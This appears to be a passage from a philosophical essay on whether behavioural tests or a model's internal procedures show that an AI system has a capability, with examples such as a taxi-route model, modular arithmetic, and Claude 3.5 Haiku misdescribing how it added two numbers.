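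The objection has some force when a test covers only part of a task. Chen and colleagues discuss a system that was trained on taxi routes and predicted routes well, but the map that researchers reconstructed from its predictions contained impossible streets. We can't tell from a score on typical routes whether the system can find its way around the city or can only continue such routes. Harding and Sharadin's appeal to the best explanation of a model's output is one way to respond to this worry.

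But these two abilities also differ in behaviour. A system that can find its way around should cope with a closed road, while one that only continues typical routes may not. The researchers found the impossible streets from sequences of the system's predictions, without looking inside the network. The procedure would add a reason to expect one result or the other before anyone closes a road. Chen and colleagues point out that people look inside a system partly to draw conclusions that go beyond the cases they have observed.

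The defender seems right about what a capability is, and the critic is often right about what we need to know before claiming that a system has one. How much the critic's point matters depends on the task. With the 59-hour clock, a tester can ask all 3,481 questions, so whether the system uses Clock or Pizza doesn't affect the conclusion. Twelve-digit multiplication has too many questions to test them all, so the procedure is the better evidence.

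Finding the right structure inside a system isn't enough to show that it has a capability, either. Chen and colleagues imagine a person whose brain encodes something corresponding to Newton's law of gravitation, but who often misapplies the law. We would hesitate to say that this person understands the law, and we certainly wouldn't say that they can use it reliably.

Sometimes the procedure is part of the task. An exam may require pupils to show their working, and a law may forbid banks from using postcodes in loan decisions. Two systems that approve the same loans are equally good at choosing borrowers, but one may break the law by using postcodes. Describing one's own method correctly is another task, which a tester can score separately. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 correctly but did not correctly describe how it did so.
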